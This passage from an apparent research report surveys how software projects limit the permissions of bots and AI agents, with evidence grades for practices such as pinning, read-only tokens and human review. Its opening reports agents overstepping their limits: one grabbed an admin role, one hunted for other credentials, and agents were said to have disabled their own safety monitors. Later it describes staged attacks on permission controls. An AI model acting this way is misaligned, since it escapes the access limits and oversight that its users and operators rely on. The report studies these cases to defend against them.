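Similar behaviour occurs in real work. In one case at Anthropic, someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing data, and it tried to assign a role with full administrative control, but the automatic reviewer blocked it. In another, an agent hit a login error and began searching for other credentials instead of asking for permission. According to The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026), OpenAI said in October 2026 that agents may have taken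 routine instructions as broader permission than anyone intended, though it had not settled on an explanation.

### Agents that run with their user's access

An agent's access often depends on whose credentials it uses. A coding agent that runs as its user can do anything the user's credentials allow, however small the task.

Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa (2026), in *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, give the example of an assistant that connects to GitHub with its user's classic personal access token. If the token has full access to repositories, the assistant gets about 40 tools, 16 of which can make changes, and can use them in every repository the user can reach. It needs two read-only tools to summarize the open issues in one repository.

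A fine-grained token limited to reading that repository would solve the problem for this task. But the next task may be to fix a failing build, which requires write access, and the one after that may involve a different repository. Many users will find it easier to keep the broad token than to create a narrow one for each task.

This kind of excess is hard to find in a review of people's permissions, because a developer who maintains 20 repositories needs write access to all of them. The access is excessive only for the agent's task. The agent usually never needed most of it, so the excess is there from the start and doesn't result from permission creep. An approval prompt doesn't narrow the access, since the agent has the same token after the user approves a single action.

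Anyone who takes over a user's account may also gain access to whatever the agent is connected to. *Monorepos make coding agents more useful* (Plumb, 2026) describes how researchers from the security company Hacktron took over an OpenAI employee's account through flaws in a community forum and in OpenAI's login system. The employee's Codex environment was connected to the company's code on GitHub, and the researchers used it to open a harmless pull request in OpenAI's internal monorepo, a single repository that holds many projects. They stopped there and did not read the source code, so the case shows that the repository was exposed but not what harm a real attacker might have done.

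Erik Avakian, a security adviser whom Plumb interviewed, recommends that companies start by checking the agent's credential rather than the agent itself. He suggests finding out whose identity the credential carries, which repositories it lets the agent read or change, and whether it gives access to other systems. He also recommends giving agents their own identities where possible, so that their access can be narrower than any employee's.

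Even if an agent has its own identity, a company can't use GitHub's permissions to limit it to reading one project's folder in a monorepo, because GitHub grants read access to the whole repository. Required reviews can stop the agent from merging changes to other projects, but they don't stop it from reading those projects' files.

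## Which governance practices reduced harm

No published study seems to have measured a reduction in harm due to any of the practices that projects use to control bots and agents. Pinning, which means referring to one exact version of an action, comes closest, because projects that had pinned tj-actions escaped the attack on it. For two other practices, researchers measured a reduction in exposure, meaning the damage someone could do with the permissions granted. Only plausible arguments support the remaining practices.

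| Practice | Grade | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Pinning actions to exact versions | Avoided harm in one attack, by an unmeasured amount | The tj-actions attack |
| Separate permissions for each step | Measured fall in exposure | 42 real jobs and ten staged attacks |
| Permissions limited to an agent's current task | Measured fall in exposure | 100 invented office tasks |
| Read-only default for the workflow token | Expected benefit only | GitHub's reasoning |
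| Fewer or narrower stored secrets | Expected benefit only | Past attacks that used such secrets |
| Human review before merging | Expected benefit only | Individual cases |
| Separate jobs and capped outputs | Expected benefit only | The design itself |
| Dependency bots | Expected benefit only | Projects became more up to date |
| Scanners | Expected benefit only | Tests of what they detect |
| Community rules for bots | Expected benefit only | Long use on Wikipedia |

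A practice can work and still get a low grade, because harm is hard to measure when attacks are rare and many victims never notice them. Even comparing the victims of a large attack can mislead. Moazen and colleagues describe a 2026 attack that left stolen secrets in the victims' own repositories. A victim with a read-only token would have had no such files, even if the malicious code had sent the secrets somewhere else. Counting visible cases would therefore make read-only tokens look more protective than they were.

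### Read-only defaults

In April 2021 GitHub let administrators choose a read-only default for the workflow token, but kept read and write access as the standard setting. It changed the standard setting nearly two years later, on February 2, 2023. GitHub left every existing enterprise, organization and repository as it was, and set these rules for new ones:

| What somebody creates | Default workflow token |
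|---|---|
| An enterprise (an account that can own several organizations) | Read-only |
| An organization inside an enterprise | Same as the enterprise |
| Any other organization | Read-only |
| A repository in an organization | Same as the organization |
| A repository in a personal account | Read-only |

Under the fourth rule, the exemption can also cover new repositories. If a company set up its organization in 2020 and never changed the setting, a repository it creates there today still gets a token with write access. A repository's age is therefore a poor guide to its default unless a person, rather than an organization, owns it.

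There seems to be no study of what the February 2, 2023 change to default token permissions achieved. Researchers could do one by comparing personal repositories created just before and just after that date. The two groups should be alike in most other ways, and the build logs of their current runs list the permissions each token received. The comparison would also show how many newer projects have workflow files that override the default by granting broad write access.

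There are good reasons to expect safe defaults to reduce harm. Abrokwah and Ghaleb found that the riskiest faults in workflow files were all omissions, and a default applies when an author leaves a setting out. AI actions with a built-in check on who can trigger them also had far fewer flaws than those without one, although projects used the two kinds for different work.

The main drawback of a read-only default is that it can break automation. When GitHub released its permission monitor in 2023, it warned that a read-only setting could break workflows that "just work" with write access. Exempting existing projects avoided this problem but left out the projects that had had the most time to accumulate permissions. The default also doesn't stop a workflow author from explicitly granting too much access.

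From March 1, 2021, GitHub (2021) gave workflow runs triggered by Dependabot a read-only token and no secrets in all repositories, including existing ones. It wanted to stop compromised dependencies from capturing secrets, and accepted that workflows that tried to write would fail. Projects that needed more access could use the `pull_request_target` trigger, which runs with the project's own permissions.

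That trigger is dangerous if the workflow then runs code from an outsider's pull request. By 2026 GitHub considered this one of the most common vulnerable patterns in workflows. In June it changed `actions/checkout`, which fetches a project's code, to refuse untrusted code from forks under commonly exploited triggers unless the workflow's author opts out. Nobody has shown that the 2021 rule made the pattern more common. But authors whose automation breaks under the new default will look for a workaround, which may be riskier.

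The new checkout default is one of several changes GitHub made between March and July 2026. InfoQ (2026) points out that many of them alter defaults instead of adding options. GitHub also restricted how less trusted workflows can modify the cache, a store of files they share with more powerful workflows. These changes can protect projects whose maintainers never open the settings page. GitHub explains which attack technique each change is meant to block, but gives no figures on whether attacks fell.

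### Separate permissions for each step

Even a read-only default leaves all the steps of a job with the same permissions. Granite, the system that Moazen and colleagues used to record what each step does, is mainly a tool for limiting each step's permissions separately. A developer first runs the workflow with trusted versions of its actions and approves a list of permissions for each step. Granite then blocks any request that goes beyond the list.

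In the 42 over-privileged jobs that Moazen and colleagues rated for severity, Granite cut the average number of steps with write access from six to one per job. It also blocked all ten of their staged attacks, including some in which the attacker tried to get around its limits, for example by searching for the real token, reusing another step's identifier or contacting GitHub directly.

This is the best evidence for any of the permission controls, because it comes from real jobs and includes attempts to defeat the system. But an attacker who takes over the one step that still has write access can do as much damage as before, so removing write access from 83.3% of the steps doesn't remove the same share of the risk. A malicious step can also alter a file that a later step saves to the repository using its own legitimate permission.

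Granite slowed steps by 7.9% on average while enforcing limits and by 16.5% while recording permissions. Recording slowed composite actions, which bundle several steps into one, by 51.5%. A bigger limitation for many projects is that Granite works only on machines they run themselves, because GitHub's own machines can't be modified to run it.

Maintainers also have to keep the list up to date. Granite identifies a step partly by its position in the job, so maintainers have to record the permissions again when the job's structure changes. Such changes may be frequent, since Rostami Mazrae and colleagues found that 7.3% of workflow files change in a given week and that most of the changes concern jobs and their steps. If a maintainer forgets to update the list, a step that lacks a permission fails visibly, but a permission that a step no longer needs stays on the list unnoticed, so permission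 creep can still occur.

GitHub offers a free monitor that works out the minimum permissions for a whole job. It routes the job's requests through a local program, records them over several runs and recommends a permissions block. In the Granite tests, it missed the write permission that two jobs needed to publish container images (packaged software), so following its advice would have broken both jobs. Some long jobs also lost their connection to GitHub while the monitor was running.

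GitHub tells developers that they can stop using the monitor once they have applied its recommendations, and can add permissions as needed. This is reasonable advice for fixing a grant that was too broad from the start, but it doesn't help with permission creep, because without the monitor nothing prompts the developer to remove a permission when the work changes.

### Stored secrets

Neither Granite nor GitHub's monitor covers stored secrets such as personal tokens and cloud keys, and the tj-actions attack spread between projects through personal tokens. GitHub (2026) announced in March that it would let owners tie a secret to a particular branch or workflow, so that an altered or unexpected workflow would not receive it. It also plans to stop letting everyone with write access to a repository manage its secrets. GitHub aimed to make both changes generally available within about six months,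 but its list of changes made by July includes neither.

A project can also do without some secrets. With trusted publishing, the package registry accepts a release from an approved workflow without a long-lived token. GitHub calls removing such credentials the most important thing a project can do against these attacks. It bases this advice on experience with past attacks and doesn't give compromise rates with and without the practice.

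In May 2026 the JavaScript registry npm, which GitHub owns, also began to offer staged publishing, where a new version waits until a person approves it with a second login factor. This could have stopped the unauthorized release of Cline's coding tool in February, which required only a publishing token. Releases that use staged publishing are no longer fully automatic. The strongest objection is that it is optional, and most workflow authors don't use optional safeguards.

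### Permissions limited to the task

A general-purpose agent may need different permissions from one hour to the next, so no single permissions block suits it well. Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, tested a system that chooses permissions separately for each task. It has three layers:

- A fixed limit on what agents in each department of a company may do.
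- A small language model that reads the task description and predicts which of 15 permissions the task needs.
- A ban on certain risky combinations, such as reading a database and sending data to outside websites.

Noyan trained the model on 500 written tasks for an invented company and tested it on 100 others. He weighted each permission from one to three by risk and measured how much of this weighted access each layer removed, compared with an agent that always holds all 15 permissions.

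| Control | Weighted exposure removed |
|---|---|
| Department limits alone | 27.9% |
| Task model alone | 84.2% |
| Both | 84.4% |
| Both, plus banned combinations | 84.4% |

Nearly all the benefit came from looking at the task. But the size of the reduction depends heavily on the starting point, which was all 15 permissions, with a combined score of 31 points. Few tasks need close to that many. The model left an average of 4.89 points per task, of which only 0.53 were unneeded. Even a perfect system would have had to leave the other 4.36, so it could have removed at most about 86% of the original 31 points.

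With both main layers in place, 23% of tasks lost a permission they needed. Before the test, Noyan had set a standard for real use of under 10% and a minimum precision, and no setting tried met both. A company that enforced the limits would have to let the affected tasks fail or ask a person for more access. People who received frequent requests might then start approving them without reading.

An attacker who can change the task description can get the model to grant too much access. The ban on combinations is meant to help if that happens. Without the model, the ban cut exposure by 11.5% to 13.6% in three departments, where it also blocked between 6% and 31% of legitimate tasks. It did not reduce exposure in the other three.

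Noyan didn't run any agents, so the study measures only exposure, and it covers permissions for databases and email, not repositories. If an agentic workflow has one fixed job, such as labelling issues, its developer can simply write a narrow permissions block. Task-level limits would be more useful for a personal coding agent that holds its user's broad token and moves between projects.

### Human review, separate jobs and output caps

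Another approach is to let an agent prepare a change but have a person or another system decide whether to apply it. With required review, GitHub won't merge a pull request until a person approves it. Khelifi and colleagues describe a similar practice in the .NET runtime project, where one agent opens only draft pull requests, or asks the responsible people for help if it can't find a reliable fix.

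The project's reviewers rejected an agent's attempt to change a cryptography test for a particular platform. Another agent, which monitors such feedback, then proposed a rule that agents should refer these cases to the specialists. Its attempt to push the change failed, but it saved the proposal as an issue, and the rule later went through a reviewed pull request. Review stopped an unwanted change and improved the agents' instructions here, but one case in a large, well-staffed project can't show how often review works.

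Review takes maintainers' time. The strongest objection is that reviewers can stop questioning a bot's proposals and approve them without paying attention. Review also covers only changes that go through a merge. The tj-actions attacker had write access and could move version tags without a pull request, and an agent that can read private data can leak it in a comment without changing any code.

GitHub's agentic format keeps the write credential away from a misled agent by having a second job carry out the agent's requests. The flaws that Wang and colleagues confirmed show that this helps little if the second job doesn't check those requests properly. Adding the second job also makes the automation more complicated.

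A cap limits how much an agent can do through the second job. For example, the triage workflow from kubestellar/console can add at most three labels in a run. The cap takes little effort to add, and three wrong labels are easy to remove. But it limits only the number of actions, not their content, so it suits labels better than comments, since a single comment can publish a password. The cap also applies only to requests that go through the second job, and this workflow's settings grant `issues: write` as well. A cap set too low will sometimes block legitimate work.

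Since June 2026, GitHub has also let owners restrict which people and events can start a workflow. GitHub's March plan includes a trial mode that lets all runs go ahead but records the ones a rule would have blocked. If owners shared these records, researchers could estimate how much legitimate work a rule would stop and how many runs by outsiders it would prevent.

### Pinned versions and dependency bots

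If a workflow pins an action to a commit hash, which identifies one exact version, an attacker can't affect the workflow by moving the action's tags. This mechanism is clear enough to count as evidence that pinning prevented harm, though nobody has compared pinned and unpinned projects across many attacks.

Few workflows pin all their dependencies. Fares and colleagues checked 54 workflows from large technology companies by hand and found 330 unpinned dependencies, with at least one in 45 of the workflows. They chose the 54 for variety, so the exact share doesn't apply to GitHub as a whole, but these companies probably have stricter security practices than most projects.

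Pinning takes work because someone has to replace the hash each time an action is updated. GitHub admits this is hard to manage at scale. An action can also call other actions, and someone who pins the first has no easy way to see or pin the rest. GitHub plans to add a section to workflow files that would lock every action, whether called directly or indirectly, and stop the run if the code doesn't match the locked version. By July, GitHub had not listed this among its completed changes either.

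The strongest objection to pinning is that it blocks fixes as well as malicious updates. Versions 4.0.0 to 4.1.2 of GitHub's `download-artifact` action had a known vulnerability. A project that follows the `v4` tag gets the corrected version automatically, but one pinned to 4.1.2 stays vulnerable until somebody updates the pin. Similarly, GitHub also added the safer checkout default to older versions of the checkout action, but a workflow pinned to a commit from before the change won't receive it.

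Dependency bots can keep pinned actions up to date by proposing a new hash for each release. Rostami Mazrae and colleagues recommend using them more widely. In their data, the median repository had three workflow files, and each file changed every 159 days on average, so a typical project edits one roughly every two months. A project that waits for its next routine edit to pick up a security fix could run a vulnerable version for months. The data cover how often people maintain workflows, but not whether better-maintained workflows suffer fewer attacks.

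An update bot adds noise, has write access to the code, and can propose a malicious release before anyone has recognized it as malicious. Since July 2026, Dependabot has waited until a release is at least three days old before proposing a routine update, but it still proposes security fixes immediately. GitHub chose this delay because attackers rely on speed. Three days would have been long enough to avoid the altered reviewdog action, which was in place for less than two hours. But a malicious release that goes undetected for more than three days can still get through.

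### Scanners

A project could use scanners that look for risky settings in workflow files to find excess permissions, but scanners disagree about what to report. Fares and colleagues compared nine, and the four that reported excessive permissions gave very different counts for the same 2,722 workflows.

| Scanner | Warnings | Workflows affected | What it looks for |
|---|---|---|---|
| scorecard | 2,349 | 1,600 | Mainly a missing permissions block at the top of the file |
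| zizmor | 2,296 | 1,046 | Permissions that look broad, including those of single jobs |
| poutine | 47 | 47 | Permissions in high-risk cases, such as workflows that outsiders can influence |
| actionlint | 24 | 24 | Invalid settings and broad write access for the whole file |

In the hand-checked sample of 54 workflows, 61% of scorecard's warnings about excessive permissions, injected commands and risky triggers were correct, and it found 60% of the real weaknesses of these three types. zizmor found 71% of them, but a smaller share of its warnings were correct. poutine found only 4%. The study used scanner versions from mid-2025, so newer versions may do better.

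Scanners are free and quick to run, and most of the work is sorting through false alarms. A maintainer who receives hundreds of doubtful warnings may ignore them all, as people do with noisy bots. A more basic problem is that scanners check the file but not the repository's default setting, and they usually can't determine what a job needs. They can flag broad permissions, but can't determine whether those permissions are still needed.

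Removing permissions is also harder to automate than pinning. Three of the nine scanners can replace tags with exact hashes automatically, but none of the four that report excessive permissions can produce a corrected file. A developer has to decide what to remove and risks breaking the workflow. Fares and colleagues didn't track whether projects acted on the warnings, so they couldn't measure whether exposure fell.

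### Community rules

Wikipedia has relied on bots for much longer than most software projects and has firmer rules for them. Erlenhov and colleagues explain that a bot there must have "bot" in its name and a public page that describes what it does, and that any member of the community can turn it off at any time. The name and page help people work out who is acting and why, and the shutdown rule lets them stop a malfunctioning bot without waiting for its owner.

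Wikipedia's bot policy also removes some unused permissions. A bot loses its approvals and special status if neither the bot nor its operator has been active for two years. The operator gets a week's notice and has to apply again to bring the bot back. GitHub has no such limit for installed Apps. Wikipedia's rule still leaves some unused permissions in place, because an idle bot keeps its approvals as long as its operator is still editing, and an active bot can keep approvals it no longer uses.

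These rules require volunteers to spend time reviewing applications and keeping descriptions up to date. Copying the stop rule directly would also be risky. Anyone with an account can comment on a public code repository, so a stop command open to everyone would let an attacker switch off a security bot. Projects could instead let all maintainers stop a bot, not just the person who installed it.

The Coq project's developers write and maintain their own bot, coqbot. Only authorized maintainers can ask it to merge, and Zimmermann and colleagues report that this became the main way of merging for all maintainers. But anyone can post a script that reproduces a bug and ask the bot to find a smaller example, so the project has to keep outsiders' scripts away from the credentials the bot uses to merge.

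The team can change coqbot quickly when people object. The bot once refused to test any pull request that was not up to date with the main code, and the developers replaced that rule after a few weeks of complaints. This control takes effort from a team of about 30 maintainers, including a core team of about ten, and several of them have worked on the bot since 2018. This account comes from the people who built coqbot, and they did not measure errors or security.

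Wikipedia and Coq also differ in whose permissions a bot uses when a person gives it a command. Wikipedia prefers the edit to go through that person's own account, so that person's limits apply. In some cases it allows the bot's account, on conditions that include disclosing who gave the command. coqbot merges with its own access, so only its check of who is asking prevents an unauthorized merge. An agent that anyone can call from a comment needs at least as careful a check, because its task is less predictable than a merge.

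Even simple rules can be hard to establish. When the Linux distribution Fedora wrote a policy for bot accounts, it left out a proposal that their names should end in "bot". In Fedora's *please document bot account policy*, one participant suggested adding the naming rule as a recommendation, along with a field in the account system to mark bots. Rules will also do little to change what contributors install if contributors can't find them, and the same participant complained that finding such policies required "archeology".

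Projects that write rules for AI need to distinguish the agents they run from outsiders who submit AI-written code. A ban on AI-written pull requests, or a duty to disclose them, may reduce the low-quality submissions that maintainers flag as slop. Neither would limit an agent the project has installed with write access. The .NET rule on cryptography tests does apply to the project's own agents, but it is a written instruction that a model can fail to follow.
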